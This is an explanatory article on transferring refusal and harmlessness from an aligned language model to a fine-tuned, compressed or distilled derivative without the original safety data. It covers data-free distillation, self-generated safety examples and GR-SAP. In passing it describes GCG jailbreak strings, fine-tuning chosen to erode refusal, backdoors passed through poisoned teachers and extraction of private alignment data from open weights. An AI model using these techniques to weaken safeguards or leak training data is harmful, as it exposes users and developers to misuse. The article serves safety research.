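# Transferring refusal and harmlessness between models without the original safety data

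## The problem: a derived model loses refusal and the safety data is missing

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A chat model that is helpful and also declines such requests is an *aligned model*. Many developers publish the weights of their aligned models, and other people fine-tune them for a special task, compress them to fit a smaller machine, or train a new model to imitate the original. The resulting *derived model* often declines fewer harmful requests than the original. The obvious remedy is to repeat the safety training, but developers seldom publish the examples they used. Researchers study whether refusal can be transferred from the aligned model to the derived one without those examples.

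Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on harmless medical questions and answers to make a clinical assistant. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested public models of this kind on 1,100 dangerous medical queries, such as requests about covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. The original chat model gave unsafe content in 1.6% of its responses. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of that model, did so in 61.2%, and 47.5% of its responses contained concrete, usable instructions. A company that wants to restore the refusals has Meta's weights and can ask the original model any question, but it doesn't have the examples Meta used to train that model to refuse.

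### How firm the evidence of loss is

UltraMedical is a bad case. Another medical fine-tune of the same chat model reached only 4.8% on the same queries. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical became safer, while three other medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) became less safe. That test used different requests, about controlling a care robot, but the conflicting results are still a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single public model, whose makers may have changed many things at once.

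Comparisons with a known starting model or known training data are better evidence. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They used LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from about 7% to between 33% and 38%, depending on the test set. Asif and Amiri attribute the loss of refusal to damage to the internal structure that underlies it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in multi-turn conversations, compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were derived from. The safety score, where higher is safer, fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion.

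The loss can also be hard to notice. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a medical fine-tune of the older Llama-2-7B-Chat that still refused all of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The same model failed 31% of the time against GCG, an automated search for strings of text that break refusal. A clean score on plain requests is therefore weak evidence that refusal is robust. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal, sometimes severely, and the only way to know by how much is to test the particular model.

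### Refusal, harmlessness and where they come from

*Refusal* means declining a request because it is harmful. *Harmlessness* is the wider disposition not to give harmful answers, whether or not the model refuses outright. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's o3 model two versions of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model refused the version that sounded malicious and fully answered the neutral one, although both required the same information. Its refusals depended on the apparent intent of the request, so it was not reliably harmless.

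Neither property comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. Developers add both in *post-training*. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and goes on to a stage that rewards or ranks the model's own answers. In the OpenAI recipe, the supervised stage shows a model the written safety policy together with a request and records its reasoning and answer. It then trains the model to produce the same output without seeing the policy. In the reinforcement learning stage each answer $i$ earns the reward

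$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i,$$

where $h_i$ is a helpfulness score and $s_i$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A safe but useless answer earns little, so the model has a reason to offer a safe alternative instead of a bare apology.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested how much a model's safety depends on the safety examples in its training data. When they trained the plain Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations, 63.33% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful. Adding 1,000 safety examples lowered this to about 21%, 5,000 lowered it to about 7%, and about 7,700 lowered it to 3.33%. They then fine-tuned the safest version on harmless data. The share of harmful responses rose to 32.33% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and to 29.67%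 after fine-tuning on summaries of chat conversations instead.

### The missing data

A company with suitable safety data has standard ways to repair its model. It can fine-tune on harmful requests paired with safe answers, or use preference fine-tuning, which takes a safe and an unsafe answer to each request and raises the probability of the safe one relative to the other. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of fine-tuning on models whose safety they had deliberately removed. DPO, a preference method, generally restored the most safety but somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

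The original safety data is usually unavailable. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, worked with four open chat models and could obtain the alignment data of only one, OLMo2. Hsiung and colleagues built their own aligned model because the developers of most chat models do not publish how they aligned them. They also argue for keeping safety data private. In their experiments, refusal broke more easily when the fine-tuning data resembled the safety data, so an attacker who can read the safety data can pick fine-tuning examples to match. If developers accept this argument, the data will remain unavailable.

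Public safety datasets are a risky substitute. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five harmless tasks, after which an average of 6.28% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. When one training example in ten came from BeaverTails, a widely used public safety dataset, the figure was 31.60%. With Aegis, another public set, it fell to 3.62% for Llama 3 but rose from 0.95% to 2.53% for OLMo2. Hsiung and colleagues also took requests from BeaverTails for their successful safety examples, but they had Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, write the answers. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the contrast only suggests that the source of the answers matters. A safety example consists of a request and a good answer, and anyone who has an aligned model can get the answer by asking it. The company still needs the requests, or a way of managing without them.

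### Two routes: outputs and weights

People make derived models in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training on new data. Compression stores the weights with fewer bits or deletes some of them. Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. It can produce a derived model or repair one. The repair, which is the route through outputs, uses the aligned model as the teacher and the damaged model as the student.

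A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Write $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's, given a request $x$ and the part of the answer $y_{<t}$ written so far. The standard distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, added up over the positions in the answer:

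$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The inner sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it is large where the student gives little probability to a token the teacher is likely to write. For example, if the teacher opens its response to a harmful request with a word of refusal with probability 0.9, and the student does so with probability 0.1, the loss at that position is at least $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$, and training raises the student's probability of refusing.

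The formula has no term for safety. The experimenter chooses the requests in $D$, and choosing them well is most of the difficulty of doing without safety data. The answers can also be produced in different ways. An experimenter who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can have the teacher write whole answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. On average this minimises the same quantity, because the two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on the student. In *on-policy distillation* the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them.

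The other route goes through the weights. Let $\theta$ be the long list of numbers that makes up a model. For two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with the same architecture, the *weight difference* is plain subtraction, number by number. If one checkpoint is aligned and the other is its unaligned counterpart, the difference is a *safety vector*, and one can add it to a derived model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{derived}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}),$$

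where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The medical company could try this today, since Meta publishes both the plain and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. There are two reasons for caution. The difference between those versions contains everything that post-training changed, and refusal is only part of that. The addition also presupposes that a number in a given position does much the same job in all three models. That is plausible when they have *shared starting weights*, meaning that their makers trained them onward from one checkpoint, and doubtful otherwise.

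### Four meanings of "without data"

Researchers describe quite different methods as data-free, or as working without safety data. At least four claims hide behind such phrases.

| Claim | What the method may still use |
|---|---|
| Without the original alignment data | Any other safety examples, public or synthetic |
| Without any safety data | Prompts and text unrelated to safety |
| Without any natural data | Inputs that a model or an optimiser produced, harmful ones included |
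| Without any inputs at all | Only the weights of existing models |

The method of Fang and colleagues doesn't need the original alignment data, but it still uses safety examples, which the aligned model writes. Chhabra and colleagues edit the weights of the fine-tuned model directly, and they describe their method as needing no "domain-specific safety data". A medical model, for example, needs no medical safety examples. But the method still needs general safety data. It uses general harmful and harmless prompts to locate refusal inside the model, and a further set of harmful prompts to decide which part of the weights to change.

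The claims cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. A method that distils on collected cooking questions uses natural data but no safety data, while one that distils on machine-written harmful requests uses safety data but no natural data. Only a method that uses no inputs at all satisfies every claim in the table, and even that method can depend on safety data without anyone noticing, because the natural way to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values on a set of harmful requests. A filter model that screens synthetic examples was also built with somebody's safety data. The following sections state which claims each method satisfies and what data it still uses.

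### Measuring success

The most common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The same model can score very differently on plain requests and on requests reworded to get past its training, as the medical Llama-2 did. A test that counts every response without a refusal as a successful attack also penalises safe, general answers, which the newer OpenAI training encourages.

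A *harmful-response score* instead measures whether a model's answers are unsafe. Fang and colleagues report the share of responses that a separate classifier flags as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues put 1,900 unsafe questions to each model and take a majority vote of three judge models, which agreed with human annotators at a level of 0.84. These scores are mainly useful for measuring change within a single experiment. Scores from different judges and question sets are not comparable, so a model that scores 6% in one paper may be less safe than one that scores 10% in another.

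Neither the attack success rate nor the harmful-response score penalizes unhelpfulness, so a model that answers every message with an apology gets a perfect score of zero on both. Li and colleagues came close to this case when they placed Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small filter model, in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The filter blocked nearly all of the dangerous queries, and unsafe responses fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the chat model had been handling most of those queries well by declining the dangerous part and pointing to safe help. On a 100-point scale of this safe helpfulness, the chat model scored 96.2 alone and 1.3 with the filter. The filter also blocked roughly 7% of harmless clinical questions.

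An evaluation should therefore also measure over-refusal and retained task skill. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and it is most informative on requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about sedative doses. *Retained task skill* is the derived model's accuracy on its intended task, which was 79.2% on the exam questions in the MedQA experiment. A repair that restored refusal but lowered that accuracy by twenty points would be of little use to the medical company.

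Papers in this literature also often report a different measure, the *misalignment rate*, which is the share of answers to ordinary users that are malicious or give bad advice. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, uses a typical method. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test, with 44 prompts, on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse and had rewarded for answering every query. Its misalignment rate was only 7%, so a model can have a low rate with almost no refusal training.

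Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) state in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that their test, 240 sentences for the model to complete, does not measure "willingness to comply with harmful requests". They compare a model fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned on secure code to subtract the damage that any fine-tuning can do. That design is right for their purpose, but the medical company's problem is the damage they subtract.

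## Data-free distillation: inventing inputs from the teacher alone

The distillation loss is an average over requests, and the medical company has no collection of requests that would bring out refusals. Researchers in image classification met the same obstacle years earlier when they wanted to compress a large classifier into a small one. The large classifier's training photographs were often private, proprietary or too numerous to pass on. They developed *data-free knowledge distillation*, which trains the student on substitute images, most of them made with the teacher's help. The loss is the same as for language models, except that the probabilities are over classes such as "frog" and "truck" instead of tokens, and there is only one position to score.

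### A generator that searches for disagreement

In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, Micaelli and Storkey (2019) replaced the dataset with a third network. This *generator*, $G$, turns a list of 100 random numbers $z$ into an image. Training pulls the loss in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta} \, \max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{z} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(G_\phi(z)) \,\big\|\, S_\theta(G_\phi(z))\big).$$

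Here $\theta$ denotes the student's weights and $\phi$ the generator's, and the teacher $T$ stays fixed. The generator learns to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree, and the student learns to match the teacher on those images.

In each training round, the generator turns a batch of new random numbers into images, and the teacher and student both assign probabilities to the classes. Suppose there are ten classes, and on one image the teacher gives "frog" a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly, while the student still gives every class 0.1. The divergence is then about 1.36 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Every step from the random numbers to this figure is differentiable, so the experimenter can calculate how each of the generator's weights affects it. The generator takes one gradient step that raises the divergence, and the student then takes ten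 steps that lower it on the same images. Since the student now does better on that kind of image, the generator has to produce a different kind to raise the divergence again in the next round. Micaelli and Storkey ran 80,000 such rounds for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Micaelli and Storkey's smallest student reached 83.69% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images, against 91.04% for the same network trained on the real data. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it reached 94.06%, against 95.88% for distillation on all 73,000 real images. SVHN is the cleaner test of data-free distillation, because they chose their training settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them unchanged on SVHN.

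Most of the invented images look like fine, meaningless patterns. Choi (2020), in *Data Free Network Quantization With Adversarial Knowledge Distillation*, objected that such images can be very far from the original data, and that this harms the student. But Micaelli and Storkey's student matched its teacher more closely near the boundaries between classes than a student distilled on real images did. They altered real test images step by step until the student moved them from one class to another, and compared the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the new class along the way. The average gap was 0.09 on SVHN and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for the student distilled on real images. Refusal also depends on a boundary, between requests a model answers and requests it declines, so this is probably the most encouraging of the image results for anyone hoping to transfer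 it.

### Running the teacher backwards

A generator can also learn from the teacher alone, without the student. *DAFL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) rewards its generator for images that the teacher confidently assigns to one class, that strongly activate the teacher's last internal layer, and that are spread evenly across the classes. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, a student trained on these images reached 98.20% accuracy. A student trained on random noise reached 88.01%, so even inputs with no content can transfer a good deal of the teacher's ability when the task is easy.

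Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Dreaming to Distill*, did without a generator. Their method, DeepInversion, starts from an image of random pixels and adjusts the pixels themselves until the teacher assigns the image to a chosen class $y$. That condition alone gives useless images, so they added a second source of information. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which store the average $m_l$ and variance $v_l$ of the activations at each layer $l$ during training. These numbers are a faint record of the training data, and DeepInversion looks for images that reproduce them:

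$$\min_{x} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x, y) + R_{\text{smooth}}(x) + \alpha \sum_l \big( \lVert \mu_l(x) - m_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x) - v_l \rVert \big).$$

The first term is small when the teacher classifies the image as $y$, the second penalises noisy pixels, and $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ are the mean and variance over a batch of invented images. With a CIFAR-10 teacher that was 95.42% accurate, the first term alone produced a student that was 13.61% accurate, hardly better than guessing. Adding the smoothness term raised the student's accuracy to 29.98%, and also matching the stored statistics raised it to 91.43%. A further term, which favours images on which teacher and student disagree, raised it to 93.26%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 140,000 invented images produced a student with 73.8% accuracy from a teacher with 77.26%.

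An optimiser that has found one good image tends to produce it again, a problem called *mode collapse*. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2021) countered this by storing every earlier image and rewarding new images that a small auxiliary network could distinguish from the stored ones. The paper compared its method, CMI, with the older methods on the same pair of networks.

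| Source of training images | Student accuracy, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Student accuracy, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| DAFL | 65.71% | 22.50% |
| Micaelli and Storkey's generator | 83.74% | 30.15% |
| DeepInversion with disagreement | 83.04% | 53.77% |
| CMI | 90.01% | 57.91% |
| Real training data | 91.12% | 65.31% |

The best method came within about a point of real data with ten classes but fell more than seven points short with a hundred, where the two generator methods lost at least half of the accuracy. Part of the reason may be coverage, since a search can miss more when there are more kinds of input to find. Researchers are still working on this problem. *PRISM* (2025) has a language model write varied descriptions for an image generator to raise recall, which here means roughly the share of the real variety that the synthetic images cover.

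### Patches from an unrelated photograph

In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) made the training inputs from a single large photograph, such as a busy city view, instead of inventing them. They cut the photograph into thousands of patches, which they rotated, sheared and recoloured, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on them. The student reached 94.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.80% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.26% and 78.06% for distillation on the real CIFAR images. A student trained this way also reached 69% on ImageNet, although almost none of the 1,000 classes appear in the photograph.

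This is possible because the teacher gives every class some probability on every patch. A patch of wall may get a slightly higher probability for bus than for bear, and thousands of such small differences together teach the student about both classes. When Asano and Saeed gave the student only the teacher's top class for each patch, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.69% to 60.75% in one setting. The choice of image mattered more, because unrelated inputs are useful only if the teacher's outputs vary across them. In the same setting, a crowded picture of animals gave 66.12%, a Hubble telescope image of space 39.68% and random noise 19.50%.

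The method uses natural data from outside the teacher's training set and needs only the teacher's outputs. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) also needs only outputs, but it synthesises its images. Hong, Zeng and colleagues found in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) that a teacher can pass on a backdoor through either synthesised or unrelated images, so neither is safe with an untrusted teacher.

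### Why sentences are harder to invent

An optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the loss improves, but it can't make the word "insulin" slightly more like "morphine", because text is made of discrete tokens. It can instead follow the gradient with respect to a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, but it usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token. An earlier method optimised embeddings this way. Converting its embeddings for an invented piece of world news to the nearest real tokens produced text that included "civilian indiana influencesidium landed gaddafi".

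*Prompting to Distill* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two further obstacles. Language models don't use batch normalisation, so they lack the stored statistics that made DeepInversion work. And if a separate language model generates the sentences, it may split text into different tokens than the teacher does, which stops gradients from passing from the loss back to that model.

Their method, PromptDFD, avoids derivatives through the text altogether. A small language model, the prompter, writes an opening of about five or six tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose weights stay frozen, continues the opening into a passage. The teacher and the student both classify the passage, and the prompter receives the reward

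$$Q = T_{c}(\hat{x}) - S_{c}(\hat{x}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the passage and $c$ is the class the teacher finds most likely. If the teacher is 95% sure that a passage is a positive review and the student only 55%, the reward is 0.40. Reinforcement learning then makes openings of that kind more likely. The student trains on the same passage, and once its confidence reaches 93% the reward drops to 0.02 and the prompter has reason to write something else. This is the search for disagreement from the image work, with a single number as feedback where the image methods had a gradient. GPT-2 keeps the text readable, which also helps: shuffling the words of the passages cost the student about two points on both datasets where Ma and colleagues tried it.

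Ma and colleagues tested it on text classifiers built on BERT, a language model from Google. The table shows how accurately a student with half the teacher's layers classified news topics (AG News) and the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb and SST-2).

| Text used for distillation | AG News | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 92.49% | 86.15% | 90.94% |
| PromptDFD, openings written by hand | 93.29% | 85.83% | 90.48% |
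| PromptDFD, trained prompter | 93.74% | 86.94% | 92.09% |
| Original training data | 94.1% | 87.05% | 91.63% |

The invented text did about as well as the original data, but ordinary Wikipedia text was only one or two points behind. The disagreement reward mattered mainly on SST-2. When Ma and colleagues rewarded only the teacher's confidence, accuracy there fell to 88.42%, worse than with Wikipedia text. The prompter had settled on odd openings that the teacher classified confidently but that taught the student little.

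The student in this table also had an advantage because its layers began as copies of the teacher's first six. A smaller student that began from separate weights still reached 87.73% on SST-2, compared with 88.30% when trained on the original data, so the copied layers don't explain the whole result. PromptDFD uses none of the teacher's training examples and no collected inputs, but it depends on GPT-2, which was trained on a large body of human text.

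### Rare refusals and the average loss

These classifiers have a short, fixed list of outputs, and the experimenters could check every class. Refusal in a chat model, by contrast, is one behaviour among thousands and appears only on certain requests. If the synthetic prompts seldom include such requests, the distillation loss hardly depends on whether the student refuses them.

Suppose a generator has written 1,000 prompts, and the teacher refuses 5 of them. The student has lost its refusals and misses all five by 4 nats. Their contribution to the average loss is

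$$\frac{5 \times 4}{1000} = 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose also that on each of the other 995 prompts the student differs from the teacher by 0.1 nats because of small differences in wording. These prompts add about 0.10 to the average, five times as much as the lost refusals, bringing the total to 0.12. A student this close to its teacher on average can still lack refusal. If the 4 nats all arise at the first token, and the teacher is practically certain to open with a refusal there, the student does so with a probability of $e^{-4}$, or about 2%.

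Longer training would improve results on those five prompts, but five examples may not be enough to restore refusal in general. A set with no refused prompts would provide no direct signal about refusal.

Searching for disagreement looks like the natural remedy because it targets the largest divergence rather than the average, and 4 nats is forty times 0.1. Choi describes the aim of the image version as minimising the worst-case loss, which is close to what a safety engineer wants. But the search can only cover cases that the generator can write. A language model that seldom writes dangerous requests may not produce the worst ones, and mode collapse could leave it with endless variations on one request about explosives and none about poisons. DAFL's requirement that all classes come up equally often has no direct counterpart here, since a chat model has no list of output classes that includes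 "refusal".

Large disagreement between teacher and student can also come from worthless inputs. Fang, Song and colleagues point out that such images may be outliers, so they reward disagreement only where both models still choose the same class. This is sensible for photographs but would be a mistake for refusal, because there would be no reward on exactly those requests that the teacher declines and the student answers.

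A simpler remedy is to raise the share of refused prompts in the mixture. The teacher's own responses show which prompts it refuses, so nobody has to label them. If the teacher refused 500 of the 1,000 prompts, the same error of 4 nats on those prompts would add 2 nats to the average instead of 0.02. At a rate of 5 in 1,000, however, the company would have to generate about 100,000 prompts to collect those 500.

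### Successors for chat models

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no published test that applies disagreement-seeking generation to refusal in chat models, so it is unknown whether the image results carry over. The small gain over Wikipedia text in PromptDFD is a reason for modest expectations.

Recent work on language models has mostly shifted to having a capable model write the training data, starting from some real examples. In *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the teacher writes new examples from a small seed dataset, part of which is held out to diagnose the student. This diagnosis serves a similar purpose to the disagreement reward, but it can reveal only weaknesses that the seed data covers. If the seed data includes no harmful requests, the diagnosis will probably miss lost refusals.

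*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) reports that synthetic text helped students only to a limited extent when mixed with human-annotated data, because noisy examples diluted the good ones. It proposes training on the synthetic text first, then distilling on the annotated data. A company with a few trustworthy safety examples might likewise do well to save them for last.

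Having no data at all may be an unnecessary restriction. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls the data-free setting "not really practical" for compression, because anyone who distils a model usually has some data to check the result and can spare a few examples for training. Similarly, the medical company needs a few harmful requests to measure an attack success rate, and it could use some of them as seeds as long as it tests on others. Unlike the image researchers, it can also get prompts from an aligned chat model, which can write harmful requests as well as respond to them.

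## Having the aligned model write its own safety examples

An aligned chat model can write user requests without being told to. In post-training it learned from conversations in a fixed format, the *chat template*, whose special markers show where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's answer starts. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no message after it, and let the model continue. In the training conversations a user's message always followed that marker, so the model wrote one.

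The model stops when it produces the marker that ends a message. The program then puts the finished request into the full template, and the same model answers it as it would a user's request. Because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, repeating the procedure gives varied requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote three million of them in about an hour and a half on four GPUs, and answering them took another 50 hours.

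These conversations carry over much of what the model learned in post-training. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama-3-8B on 300,000 conversations that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had written. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to general requests, the fine-tuned model won 25.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length. Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 22.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the fine-tuned model scored only 47.9%, while Meta's scored 71.7%.

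Ordinary users seldom ask for anything dangerous, and the model's imitations of their requests are seldom dangerous either, which limits their use for teaching refusal. A filter model flagged less than 1% of the conversations as potentially harmful. Fast generation helps, since at the speed above the model writes 100,000 requests in about three minutes. But the model still chooses the subjects, so even a large set can miss whole kinds of harm. Distillation on prompts unrelated to safety would use the other 99% instead.

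### How much private data comes out

Xu and colleagues suspected that the models partly remember the requests in their training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version only the opening tokens of its template, collected a million samples, and searched for the closest match to each among the 939,000 conversations used for supervised fine-tuning.

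The result depends heavily on how one measures closeness. The usual way is to count the characters that differ. Barbero and colleagues instead used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a pair as a match if the similarity was at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples. In one pair, both texts asked for the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$ and gave the same working, but most of the wrong answer options differed. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while the character similarity was only 0.699, far below the customary threshold of 0.9. They estimate that matching characters misses at least nine-tenths of the data that comes out of the model.

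The average sample was much less similar to its best match than that pair, with a mean similarity of 0.892, which is below the paper's own threshold. Samples generated from the start-of-text token alone, without the user marker, already averaged 0.857. A high score doesn't prove that the model memorised a particular conversation, since a model that has learned the general style of exam questions will sometimes produce something similar to one of 939,000 examples. But coincidence is unlikely to explain the same sum with the same working, so some of the data does come out nearly intact. Examples that closely resembled others in the training data were easier to recover. If safety data behaves the same way, common kinds of harmful request will be easier to recover than unusual ones.

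Barbero and colleagues also trained the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted conversations, filtered with Google's Gemini 2.5. It performed about as well as a model trained on the original data on several benchmarks (60.5% against 61.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge), but did much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). None of the eight benchmarks tested refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether extracted data would teach it.

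A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore discloses part of its post-training data too. This weakens Hsiung and colleagues' case for keeping safety data private, because an attacker may be able to sample something close to it. Models can even reproduce questions used only in reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly reward repeating them. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open model, reproduced at least one such question word for word. The method doesn't immediately work on closed models, because the services that run them add the template themselves. The phrase "without the original alignment data" may also not be strictly accurate, since a company that trains on such samples may be using some of the original data without having been given it.

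### From safety keywords to refusals

GR-SAP, the method of Fang and colleagues, uses this kind of sampling to generate harmful requests. It starts from 38 safety keywords, such as "terrorism", "self-harm" and "privacy violation". For each keyword, the researchers use a fixed prompt to tell the model that it has refused a request of that kind and to ask it to repeat the request. They also write the first few words of the reply, so the model only has to complete the quotation. The model does this 512 times per keyword, producing 19,456 requests, and then answers each one as if a user had sent it.

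The program then discards the most and least predictable 5% of requests, as measured by a small language model, along with near-duplicates and requests whose embeddings are too far from their keyword's. Next, WildGuard, an outside filter model, checks for unsafe answers, which usually make up less than a tenth of the total. For each unsafe answer, the program sends the request back to the model with the words "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." and replaces the old answer with the new one.

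Finally, the experimenters mix these examples into the fine-tuning data, one safety example for every nine task examples. Up to half of the safety examples have revised answers, far more than their natural share. For the MedQA exam questions, the mixture had 9,216 examples, about 920 of them about safety. Writing and cleaning the safety data took about 13 minutes on a single GPU.

The table gives the average share of unsafe responses on four sets of harmful requests. All columns except the first are averages over fine-tuning on five harmless tasks.

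| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With GR-SAP | With Aegis | With BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.50% | 2.53% | 14.01% |
| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | 0.58% | 3.62% | 31.60% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 10.70% | 11.78% | 42.21% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | 13.68% | 12.81% | 43.42% |

GR-SAP lowered the figure for every model. Neither public dataset did, although Aegis did slightly better than GR-SAP on Mistral. Task performance usually fell by less than one percentage point. Mistral was the exception, losing about four points on MedQA and nine on a test of pronouns, although the pronoun result varied widely between runs.

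GR-SAP also left all four models safer than they had been before fine-tuning. In Fang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, mixing in the model's own requests and answers unchanged gave 5.91%, hardly better than the 6.28% with no safety data. The three filters made no real difference. Discarding the unsafe answers gave 4.99%, and revising them gave 0.58%. Nearly all of the benefit came from new refusals to requests that the model had previously answered and WildGuard had picked out.

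WildGuard also graded the final models, which favors a model that has learned to refuse what WildGuard flags. Fang and colleagues compared it with another filter model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, but only on the models before fine-tuning. Both filters ranked Llama 3 and Mistral in the same order, but Mistral's unsafe share was 37.25% by WildGuard and 23.60% by Llama Guard. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but its true size is uncertain.

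A more serious gap is that Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. Their example of an unsafe answer is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would call that request harmless, and a model trained on a few hundred refusals of similar requests might start refusing to help novelists.

More safety data didn't always help. When Llama 3 was trained on maths problems, raising the share of safety examples in the mixture from 10% to 30% increased its rate of unsafe responses on one set of harmful requests from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data adds noise. It's also possible that the revised answers run out, so a larger safety set contains proportionally more of the ordinary examples, which had done little for Llama 3 on their own.

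### Is the synthetic data a faithful copy?

Fang and colleagues argue that GR-SAP works because its data closely resembles the original alignment data. Let $D_s$ be the distribution of requests in the original data and $\mu_s$ that of the answers, and let $\hat D$ be the distribution of requests the model writes and $P_\theta$ that of its answers. Write $C_s$ and $\hat C$ for the two complete datasets, requests and answers together. The gap between them then splits into two parts:

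$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C_s \,\|\, \hat C) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_s \,\|\, \hat D)}_{\text{query shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu_s(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)}_{\text{alignment residual}}.$$

The *query shift* is large if the model writes different requests from the original ones, and the *alignment residual* is large if it answers the original requests differently. Suppose half of the original requests concern weapons and half concern self-harm, while nine in ten of the model's requests concern weapons. The query shift is

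$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Counting only whether an answer is a refusal, if the original answers always refuse and the model refuses 90% of the time, the alignment residual is $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$ nats. If the model never wrote a request about self-harm, the query shift would be infinite.

The identity is simple algebra, but the claim that both parts are small needs evidence. For the query shift, Fang and colleagues compared the model's requests with OLMo 2's published ones using MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 that is near 1 when two collections of text are hard to tell apart. The model's requests scored 0.455, while the public datasets scored between 0.252 and 0.316. The model's requests are clearly the closest available, but their score is still far from 1. MAUVE is also not the divergence in the formula, and a decent score doesn't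 rule out that whole kinds of request are missing.

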